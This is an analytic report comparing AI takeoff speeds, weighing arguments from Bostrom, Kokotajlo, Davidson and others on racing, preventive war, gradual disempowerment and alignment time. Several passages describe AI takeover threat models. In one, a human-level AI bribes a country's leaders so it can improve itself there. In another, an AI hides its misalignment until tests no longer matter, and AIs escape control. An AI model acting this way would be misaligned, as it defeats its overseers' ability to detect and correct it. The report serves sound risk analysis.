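# Is a Middling-Speed AI Takeoff the Most Dangerous Kind?

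## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long one would last, and researchers discuss possibilities from minutes to centuries. Most of those who have compared the dangers think a slower takeoff is safer, because people would have longer to notice and fix faults. A less common view is that a medium-speed takeoff, lasting months to a few years, would be the most dangerous, because it would be too fast for people to correct course but slow enough for rivals to race one another and for half-understood systems to do harm.

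### Self-improvement

Most accounts of takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised his model in *Superintelligence 6* as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

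Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. As long as people supply nearly all the effort, a cleverer AI increases optimization power only a little. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so every gain in its intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

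Grace uses Google as an example of a feedback loop well short of crossover. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a long time to have a noticeable effect. If Google's products did most of what its employees needed, a 10% gain in all of them at once might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the effect of the loop would start to be noticeable.

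Bostrom expected that once AI reached human level, optimization power would rise and recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a takeoff lasting decades was the least likely kind. Grace did not think the argument held. She found one assumption the most controversial step, namely that crossover is close to human level or that growth becomes explosive even before it.

### Duration and its labels

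Takeoff duration is how long a takeoff lasts in calendar time. Bostrom classed takeoffs as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) or slow (decades to centuries). The gaps between these ranges matter little, since he was interested in what people could do during each kind of takeoff. His labels are a bigger problem, because other writers use the same words for different durations.

In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. The discussion site LessWrong divides the range in much the same place in its reference entry *AI Takeoff*, using "hard" for anything up to months and "soft" for years or decades. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who works on building human-level AI, used "semihard" for something in between. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), on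 his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he dismissed a five-minute takeoff as unlikely, partly because somebody would probably notice the system ordering hardware or behaving oddly on the network. He expected a takeoff of a few years, for example five years from human-level to superhuman AI. More recently, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, used "slow" for years and "fast" for months in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*.

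| | Days or less | Months | A few years | Decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | fast | moderate | moderate | slow |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | fast | fast | slow | slow |
| LessWrong | hard | hard | soft | soft |
| Goertzel | hard | – | semihard | – |
| Cotra | – | fast | slow | – |

Different authors would call a three-year takeoff moderate, slow, soft or semihard. In this report, a very fast takeoff lasts minutes to weeks, a middling one lasts months to a few years, and a slow one lasts decades or more.

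Authors also use different start and end points for takeoff, so two forecasts of "one year" may cover quite different periods. Bostrom counts from human-level AI to what he calls strong superintelligence, which exceeds the combined ability of human civilisation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow a second endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff mathematically, starts much earlier in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, counting from AI that could readily do 20% of economic tasks to AI that could do all of them.

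### Speed, smoothness and impact

A takeoff can be short without being sudden. Davidson argued this in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, based on the fact that training a model uses much more computing power than running it. He took an outside estimate of 3×10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and assumed that training lasted four months, which gives about 3×10¹⁸ operations a second. One pass through the model takes about 10¹² operations and produces one token (a word or part of a word). The chips that trained GPT-4 could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

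Davidson then supposed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take a hundred times as much computing power, but running the model would take only ten times as much, so the number of simultaneous tasks would grow tenfold per generation. If the model two generations on were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company would go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Davidson's best guess was that AI could then go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year. Less capable systems would already have sped up the work by then, and ability would rise along a continuous curve that had become very steep, so the scenario doesn't require a jump.

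The same confusion affects the economic definition of takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, presents Bostrom's definition alongside one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so a "slow" takeoff could easily be a middling one in calendar time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson disliked the usual labels partly because a "slow" takeoff can still be fast.

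Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is growth in what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, which is growth in its effects on the world, and expects decisions about deployment to affect the second much more. Sarma and colleagues describe a case of rapid progress inside laboratories with little sign of it in the economy. Cotra's version of a fast takeoff has a similar gap, in which AI becomes superhuman within months while physical technology barely improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less.

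Takeoff duration refers to how long AI ability takes to grow, but people outside the laboratories mostly respond to AI's impact. If a company kept the first eighteen months of a two-year takeoff secret, everyone else would have six months to respond. A government could then experience a middling takeoff in ability as something close to a very fast one, while the company's staff would have had the full two years.

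### Two comparisons and four premises

The claim is that a middling takeoff is more dangerous than both a slow one and a very fast one. These two comparisons need separate arguments, and an argument for one can count against the other. The more useful extra time would be, the stronger the reason to prefer a takeoff that lasts decades to one that lasts two years, but also to prefer two years to two days.

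The two comparisons together depend on four premises:

- People need a minimum response time to notice a danger, agree on what to do and carry it out.
- A middling takeoff is shorter than that.
- It is nevertheless long enough for harms that a very fast takeoff would skip, such as a race between rival developers or the misuse of AI only slightly more capable than people.
- The time that a middling takeoff adds, compared with a very fast one, buys less protection than it adds danger.

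A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an everyday example of a response. When users find a way to "jailbreak" a language model, getting it to ignore its restrictions, developers can patch the weakness in the next version. In a slow takeoff they could keep doing this, but the faster the takeoff, the more of the faults they would have to fix in advance.

If a takeoff is shorter than the response time, that is a reason to prefer a slow one, but not a very fast one, which would be shorter still. Whether a very fast takeoff is safer than a middling one depends on the last two premises, and much of the dispute over the final premise is about whether protection arrives gradually or all at once. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate gives no protection in year two, so a two-year takeoff might bring two years of rivalry with no protection to offset it. Patches, tests and emergency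 controls arrive gradually, with some in place after three months and more after a year. If most useful protection is of this second kind, a middling takeoff could be shorter than the full response time and still be much safer than one lasting a weekend.

### Who holds the claim

The claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a middling takeoff can end in catastrophe. This is compatible with any ranking of the speeds, including the usual one, in which danger falls steadily as takeoffs get longer. In the strong version, a middling takeoff is the most dangerous kind, so danger must rise and then fall as takeoffs get longer. Warnings that a few years would be too short support only the weak version, unless they come with a reason to think a few days would be safer.

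Hardly anyone states the strong version. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted in 2014 that people had discussed which speed was likely more than which was desirable. Writers who have addressed desirability have usually compared only two classes of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred slow takeoffs, mainly because far more people would work on safety once the danger looked imminent. LessWrong's entry reports wide agreement that a hard takeoff is more precarious. OpenAI's strategy assumed the same, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* is more doubtful. It lists several ways a gradual transition could go wrong, including people growing used to AI and dismissing the warnings, but still concludes that slow takeoff is safer on the whole.

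None of this directly refutes the strong version, because a comparison of two categories can't rank a middle one separately. LessWrong counts takeoffs that last months as hard, so its ranking groups part of the middling range with takeoffs that last a few minutes. The reasons behind the ranking are harder to dismiss, because if extra time is valuable for letting more people do more safety work, some of that value should exist after one year, not only after twenty.

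Goertzel comes nearest to the strong version. In his scenario, a human-level AI doesn't need to seize power at once. It makes a fortune on the financial markets, moves to a country whose leaders it can bribe, and improves itself there for several years while governments and companies elsewhere keep adopting similar systems because they are useful. He thought the danger was more likely to come while AI is around human level and still needs people's cooperation, because it would make deals with them, and some people want things that are very destructive to others. A very fast takeoff would pass through that stage almost at once. But Goertzel did not rank the speeds by danger, and he doubted that a far more advanced AI would want to destroy humanity at all. Bostrom expected a moderate takeoff to be turbulent as groups competed for advantage, but he did not call it the worst class either.

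The strong version is appealing because the two extremes have different problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as a muddle of political and economic competition in which nobody is really in control, and a fast one as coming with little warning, so that all the safety work must be done beforehand. A middling takeoff might combine the muddle with the shortage of time, or it might equally have a milder form of each.

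### Danger and probability

How dangerous a takeoff of a given speed would be is a separate question from how likely that speed is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar distinction about when advanced AI arrives, separating the probability of each scenario from how much good people could do if it came about.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% in a very fast takeoff, 60% in a middling one and 20% in a slow one, so that the strong version is true. If the three speeds have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, middling takeoffs contribute 30 percentage points of risk, more than the other two combined. If the probabilities are instead 49%, 1% and 50%, middling takeoffs contribute 0.6 points. The middling takeoff is the most dangerous kind in both cases, but in the second almost nobody would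 have reason to plan for it.

The most serious objection to worrying about middling speeds is that they are unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for very rapid self-improvement in his 2008 debate with Hanson, holds that self-improvement would run at a human pace only under a narrow range of conditions, which he calls a "keyhole". If he is right, the strong version could be true but of little practical use.

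The claim would still have some use, since people can affect how likely each takeoff speed is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against taking a fast takeoff as given when choosing a strategy, because the choice may itself make one more or less likely. They recommended pushing towards slower takeoffs whenever there was an opportunity. Under the strong version of the claim, that advice is safe only if the push goes far enough, because stretching a two-week takeoff to eighteen months would make matters worse.

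A comparison of dangers should also hold other things equal, which is difficult because whatever sets the speed may change the danger too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal design, which is a reason to fear it. The same opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, and so lengthen the takeoff. If middling takeoffs mostly came from opaque systems, they could be more dangerous because of that opacity rather than because of their length. The danger also depends on the character of the AI. Bostrom wrote that a fast takeoff would offer "scant opportunities for humans to deliberate". Goertzel, who quotes the passage in a 2015 review also titled *Superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom assumes the resulting AI will be bad for people. If the AI turned out to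 be benign, losing the chance to deliberate might do very little harm.

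## Arguments that a middling takeoff is worse than a slow one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff because safety researchers could study the systems they had to make safe, many more people would join the work, and power would stay more evenly spread. They counted anything lasting years as slow, so they never compared a takeoff of one or two years with one of twenty. Some of the benefits they describe would arrive within months, while others would take a decade or more.

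### Seeing the systems

Safety work done before takeoff suffers from what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness. Nobody knows what form the dangerous AI will take, so work aimed at a particular design may turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study the dangerous AI itself, or something close to it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed that this could make safety work several times more valuable.

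A one-year takeoff would also give researchers real AI systems to study, but new ones would soon replace them. Suppose AI passes through six generations on its way from human level to far beyond it. Researchers would have forty months with each generation in a twenty-year takeoff, but only two months in a one-year takeoff. If finding a serious fault and retraining the system takes three months, the slow takeoff leaves time for about thirteen attempts per generation, while the one-year takeoff doesn't leave time for one.

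A takeoff's smoothness matters as well as its length. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a plan in which developers use each generation of AI to help align the next (give it the goals they intend), for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The plan depends on small steps between generations, so a smooth two-year takeoff might suit it better than a twenty-year one with a sudden jump in the middle. It also depends on the dangers of a slightly superhuman AI resembling those of a vastly superhuman one, because practice on early systems won't help with a fault that appears only in later ones.

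Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a year would probably be too short. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he pointed out that a clever enough AI might realise it was misaligned and hide the fact until hiding no longer mattered, so tests would give developers no reliable warning. Developers might also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Kokotajlo doubted that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but he thought a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed. If these guesses are about right, many middling takeoffs would end just as studying the systems was starting to produce useful results.

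### More people doing safety work

Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on the number of people involved. They thought society might come to support safety work as widely as it supports work on climate change, and that researchers might do hundreds of times as much of it as they had ever done before. Some tasks have to be done in sequence, but they expected the amount of extra work to outweigh that.

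People can't normally join a field that fast. AI safety organisations had roughly 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, growth of about 40% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes around fourteen years. Real alarm would speed things up, because a government could find the money within weeks and engineers who already build AI could change projects almost as quickly. A tenfold increase within a year doesn't seem absurd, but an increase of several hundredfold does, at least if people have to do the work.

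How much a tenfold increase in work would achieve depends on how hard the problem is. A comment under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay recommends keeping an open mind about the difficulty, because none of the arguments about it is very robust. Suppose the total work needed is somewhere between the amount already done and 10,000 times that amount, with each tenfold band equally likely. Ten times the work already done would then have a 25% chance of being enough, and a hundred times would have a 50% chance. On these invented numbers, a one-year takeoff that produced ten times the work instead of a hundred would still keep half the benefit.

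Some safety research can't be sped up by adding people, such as a training run that takes two months regardless of how many researchers there are. Copies of an AI researcher could multiply the total amount of research labor hundreds of times within months. But developers would first have to trust those copies, and a large part of safety research is finding out whether an AI is trustworthy.

### Spreading power

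A slow takeoff gives rival developers time to catch up and the leader time to license its AI to other businesses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore expected a slow takeoff to be multipolar, with several developers or systems of similar power. They weren't sure whether a multipolar outcome was good overall. It would preserve something like the present balance of power for a while, and no single faulty or treacherous AI would decide everything, but competitors can race or fight.

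How much of this would still apply in a shorter takeoff depends on how long a lead lasts. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo considers how far ahead a group must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning an advantage large enough to take over the world. He thinks a thirty-year technological lead was plausibly enough during the Industrial Revolution. If takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs ten to a hundred times as fast, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

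The review also corrects a mistake in Kokotajlo's original argument, which overlooked that leads shrink as progress speeds up. If everybody innovates ten times as fast, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind supplies most of the acceleration for both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for published discoveries that everyone can use.

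A one-year takeoff driven by a single company's own AI researchers would depend mostly on secrets, so rivals would gain little from the leader's progress. A rival that started six months late would be behind by half the length of the takeoff. In a twenty-year takeoff the same delay would hardly matter, and spies, departing staff and licensees would have years to spread what the leader knew. Of the three benefits, a one-year takeoff would probably lose this one most completely.

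### Buying ten years

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, has written a detailed proposal for gaining more time. In its *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make laboratories more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Developers would publish the designs, training methods and alignment techniques from their frontier training centres, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That would let outsiders help with safety and let competitors catch up.

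Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. With the plan in place, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. The extra years can't explain all of the difference, because the plan also changes who can see the research and who shares in its results. The plan's authors give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

A delay meant to slow takeoff could instead make it very fast if the agreement collapsed. Computing power would keep accumulating during the delay, so developers might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much and go through takeoff faster than if nobody had waited. To prevent this, the plan would have countries destroy the data centres they had built since the deal.

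### Getting used to AI

A slower takeoff also gives people more time to become complacent. The more capable AI becomes without a disaster, the more alarmist the warnings sound, even if the dangerous threshold still lies ahead. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on AI, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to switch off systems that people need.

People may also examine one large risk more carefully than a series of small ones. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN assessed whether its particle collider posed a threat to the world. Both projects had an obvious moment to check, though both got a reassuring answer, so neither shows that a worrying one would have stopped them. A slow takeoff may have no obvious moment to check. Ten upgrades that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe carry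 a combined risk of nearly 10%, but people may not think any single upgrade is risky enough to stop for.

Small steps also have advantages. Engineers who change a system a little at a time are more likely to notice when it starts behaving strangely, and an accident along the way could lead to safety rules like those for nuclear power stations. Complacency is a problem in a middling takeoff too. If the same ten upgrades came over two years, developers would have about ten weeks to examine each one. Although people would have less time to grow complacent, they would also have less time to recover from it.

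### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a more thorough form of dependence, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over the work, they need people less, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. People could lose all influence even if no AI seizes power.

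People may still do much of the work early on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be in charge.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to recover their influence. Davidson is fairly hopeful that they could recover it. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that because the process is gradual, people could study it and respond as it happened, with powerful AI to help them. He also doubts that disempowerment would reach everyone, since some people would still own capital even if nobody earned wages, and governments could tax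 AIs' earnings. If the AIs were aligned, political and business leaders could ask truthful assistants what was about to happen to them. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even if developers solved technical alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

However, owning something on paper may not give people much control over it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings noticed they were losing that say. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

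In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain people who organise, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička is only partly reassured by this, because he also expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

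The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. A loss of influence that took three years would fit inside a middling takeoff and leave people little time to notice the trend, build a movement and rewrite the tax system. Thirty years would give them a better chance of changing course, although they would also have become more dependent on AI. Gradual disempowerment is therefore at least as good a reason to fear a middling takeoff as a slow one.

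### Where takeoff ends

Even a smooth takeoff might eventually leave people without the resources they need to live. Suppose that the early AIs behave well, that defences keep pace with attacks, and that everyone agrees to leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has plenty of material. The AIs would still compete. Those that took more resources could make more copies of themselves, so over many generations they would come to outnumber the rest. AIs that spared resources for humans, who are slow and use a lot of them, would be at a disadvantage. AI generations could pass very quickly, so people who had not altered themselves to keep up might die out within decades. Much of this reasoning comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has been growing faster than population and people can afford to be generous.

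The AIs might see this coming and agree to prevent it. They would have to do so while those that still cared about people were strong enough to enforce the agreement, and whatever enforced it would need enormous power and might not use it well. This is a good reason to get the early systems right, but not to prefer a two-year takeoff, which would leave less time for that and bring on the same competition sooner.

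Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the speed matters very little. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years until somebody has an insight that takes six more years to mature. In either case, they argue, AI keeps improving, people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up, and AI gains more and more power. Once some group of AIs can take the planet's resources, the outcome depends on whether some of them care deeply about people.

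The pathway could affect that last condition. If research can change what AIs care about, twelve years of it should give people a better chance of success than six months. If nobody can solve alignment at any speed, all takeoffs have the same outcome, and the advantage of a slow one is that people live longer first. Duration matters most on a view like Kokotajlo's, in which alignment is probably solvable but not in a few months.

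### Starting sooner in order to go slower

Waiting before takeoff might make the takeoff faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument on OpenAI's behalf, although neither of its two writers fully accepts it. Four of the premises, which date from 2023, concern coordination: there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all of them were Western, most of them took the risks seriously, and training needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. These conditions would make it easier for developers to agree to slow down during takeoff, and any of them could change if takeoff started later.

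Another premise concerns compute overhang, which is available computing power that nobody has yet used to train more capable AI. The more overhang there is, the further AI can jump when somebody uses it. If overhang is low now and likely to grow, developers who start early will make smaller jumps.

Starting early leaves less time to prepare before takeoff, so the argument also requires a month during takeoff to be worth more than a month before it. A commenter on the post guesses that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months. By that estimate, the pause does more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter estimates that a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it for alignment research, because researchers learn so much more from advanced systems.

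Some of the argument's premises about coordination have held up better than others. Agreement among Western companies no longer looks sufficient, given that the AI Futures Project's plan starts with a deal between the US and China. But the computing power is still hard to hide, since about 99% of what matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Another commenter raised the more basic objection that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company might develop AI sooner, find that takeoff was fast anyway, and have given up preparation time for nothing. The argument also doesn't require takeoff to last decades, so it could favour a middling takeoff of several years as easily as a slow one.

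Arguments like these can establish the direction of an effect but not its size. Longer study of AI reduces the danger and deeper dependence on it increases the danger, so whether a one-year takeoff is more dangerous than a twenty-year one depends on how much of each the extra years would bring. The available figures, from "hundreds of times" as much safety work to a 15% risk of catastrophe, are guesses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledged that a better understanding of the scenarios could outweigh their case for pushing towards slow takeoffs.

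## Arguments that a middling takeoff is worse than a very fast one

Bostrom thought people would have some chance to respond to a moderate takeoff, but not much time to analyse it, try different approaches or solve hard coordination problems. New political institutions, surveillance regimes and network security protocols would take too long to set up, so people would have to rely on existing ones. In a takeoff of minutes or days, they might at most manage a simple, pre-planned action such as opening the briefcase with the nuclear codes.

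On the arguments so far, the longer takeoff looks safer. The case for the shorter one depends on the harm that people and poorly understood AIs could do in the extra months. Bostrom expected individuals and groups to compete for advantage, causing political, social and economic turbulence. In his example, cheap digital workers flood the labour market over a few years, and mass protests push governments to guarantee incomes or tax employers who use the new workers. Small groups could gain unusual influence during the upheaval. It might also hinder a sensible response, but Bostrom thought it might instead make people accept more radical solutions than they otherwise would.

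### Racing

A race needs at least two developers who think they can win. Bostrom examined six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by roughly one month to five years. With gaps like these, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly end before the runner-up's began, while a year's delay would matter little in a takeoff lasting decades. In a takeoff of a year or two, the runner-up would be far enough behind to be frightened but close enough to think it could still catch up.

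Suppose two companies can each spend two months testing every new AI before using it to build the next one. A company that skips the tests gains two months per generation on a rival that doesn't. The companies might prefer that both of them test, but each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies it to the race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can).

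The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks companies are already cutting corners in this way, according to his paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Governments might take bigger risks than companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. By comparison, when the Manhattan Project's physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere, Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

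Openness could reduce the pressure to race. According to Lawfare, the *AI 2040* plan asks the US and China for transparency partly to prevent a race. The two countries would probably need to agree on this before a middling takeoff began, because Bostrom's point about new institutions also applies to inspection regimes.

However, developers can also race before takeoff. A developer who expects takeoff to last three days has even more reason to hurry beforehand, since coming second would be worth nothing. A very fast takeoff would therefore avoid only the racing that happens during takeoff, though that may well be the most dangerous part, because developers would be skipping tests on far more capable AIs.

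### Preemptive attack

A government that doesn't expect to win the race might try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that any state that bids for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They hope the threat will deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. As precedents for preventive action, they mention that Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers that feared being overtaken have sometimes started preventive wars. He recommends mutual restraint and assurance to keep the US and China from doing the same.

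IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence.
- China will therefore sabotage or attack the American project.
- The US will back down rather than risk a third world war.

If all three are true, the threat stops the project without a fight. The situation is dangerous if China is willing to attack and the US won't back down. That situation also takes time to develop, because Chinese officials would have to discover the project, believe it was close to success, and plan an operation. They couldn't do all that in three days, but they probably could in two years.

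As with racing, though, fear of a very fast takeoff could lead a government to attack earlier. A government that expected to have no time once takeoff started would have to attack beforehand, on weaker evidence. It might attack a project that was years from success.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one. That second judgment gives some support to the fear of middling takeoffs. A state that went from human-level AI to overwhelming superiority in a weekend wouldn't need to fight for its monopoly. If the same process took two years, the state might see a rival closing the gap and attack while it was still ahead.

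Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening paper in the RAND collection, comes closer than most to arguing that faster is safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals' AI can do or how their rivals intend to use it, because that is when states are most likely to miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. But she is worried about the period before AGI, whereas takeoff starts at about the point when AGI arrives, and a secret two-week takeoff would be fast but not transparent. Brundage draws the opposite conclusion about speed, since he thinks the pace of competition is why companies and countries neglect safety.

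### Military use of AI

Armed forces could start using AI long before it was vastly superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues say it might make possible cyberweapons that destroy a country's infrastructure, sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are, and defences that stop ballistic missiles. The length of the takeoff would affect which of these mattered, because generals could use new software within weeks, but a worldwide network of sensors or interceptors would normally take years to build. Unless AI had already transformed manufacturing, a one-year takeoff would mostly bring cyberweapons, better planning and upgrades to existing drones.

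James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that AI would allow a country to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its control systems off the network. If he is right, a country with much better AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike was technically impossible. A middling takeoff seems especially likely to produce such fears, because month-old intelligence about a rival's AI would be out of date.

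Arms control would be difficult too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI without seeing a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the US make itself more resilient and learn to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. Both proposals would work better with several years' notice.

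In a middling takeoff, armies might also come to depend on AI they haven't had time to understand. A force without AI would be outmatched, so commanders would find it hard to remove a system they had doubts about. In a very fast takeoff, armies would be using only the AI they had installed beforehand.

### Hurried fixes

Developers in a middling takeoff would have time to find and patch some faults, but perhaps not to find out whether the patches worked. Suppose their tests can detect 80% of the ways an AI might be dangerous. After a few months of adjustments, the AI passes the tests and every known fault is gone. The tests can't detect the other 20%, but the developers may trust the clean results enough to give the AI control of the next round of research. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that safeguards on current AI are only partly reliable and that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale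 tests of the later stages of self-improvement.

This is a good reason to prefer twenty years to one year, but a weaker reason to prefer three days to one year. A developer in a three-day takeoff wouldn't remove even the 80%, unless they had done so before it began. A hurried fix makes matters worse only if it persuades someone to go ahead who would otherwise have stopped.

That could happen before takeoff begins. A company that expects to patch problems as they arise may start with an AI it doesn't fully trust, while one that expects takeoff to be over in three days might insist on much stronger evidence of safety first. This would favour very fast takeoffs only if developers predicted the speed correctly and responded with caution. The pressure to race makes such caution doubtful.

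### Several unsafe AIs

A very fast takeoff would probably produce one dominant AI. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several at the same time. If four developers each have an independent 20% chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 59%, compared with 20% for a single developer.

The real difference could be smaller, because developers who used similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and because three well-behaved AIs might be able to contain a fourth that wasn't. But containment may only delay a catastrophe. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a future in which people use AIs they can control to detect and stop dangerous self-improvement elsewhere. This works for a while, but they never fully solve alignment, and groups of powerful, partly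 aligned AIs end up dominating the solar system.

A longer takeoff also gives more people access to AI that is only slightly more capable than they are. Despite limited expertise, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group guided by AI could make a pathogen that spreads by itself. They think attackers would have the advantage, because cures are slow to develop and the operators of power grids and waterworks can leave known software faults unpatched for years. Fearon likewise considers the spread of such weapons to small groups a bigger threat than war between great powers.

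A takeoff lasting a few days would leave terrorists little time to get hold of the new AI, let alone use it, but it wouldn't remove the threat from AI already available when takeoff started.

### Decisive power in a longer takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes one argument for a longer takeoff, that rivals would have time to keep up and so no single group could take over. He gives at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, will become able to take over the world even in a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times.

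Kokotajlo thinks a lead of three years or less could be decisive during takeoff, because weapons go out of date quickly. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 roughly equal to 400 points in chess ratings, which means winning about 90% of the time.

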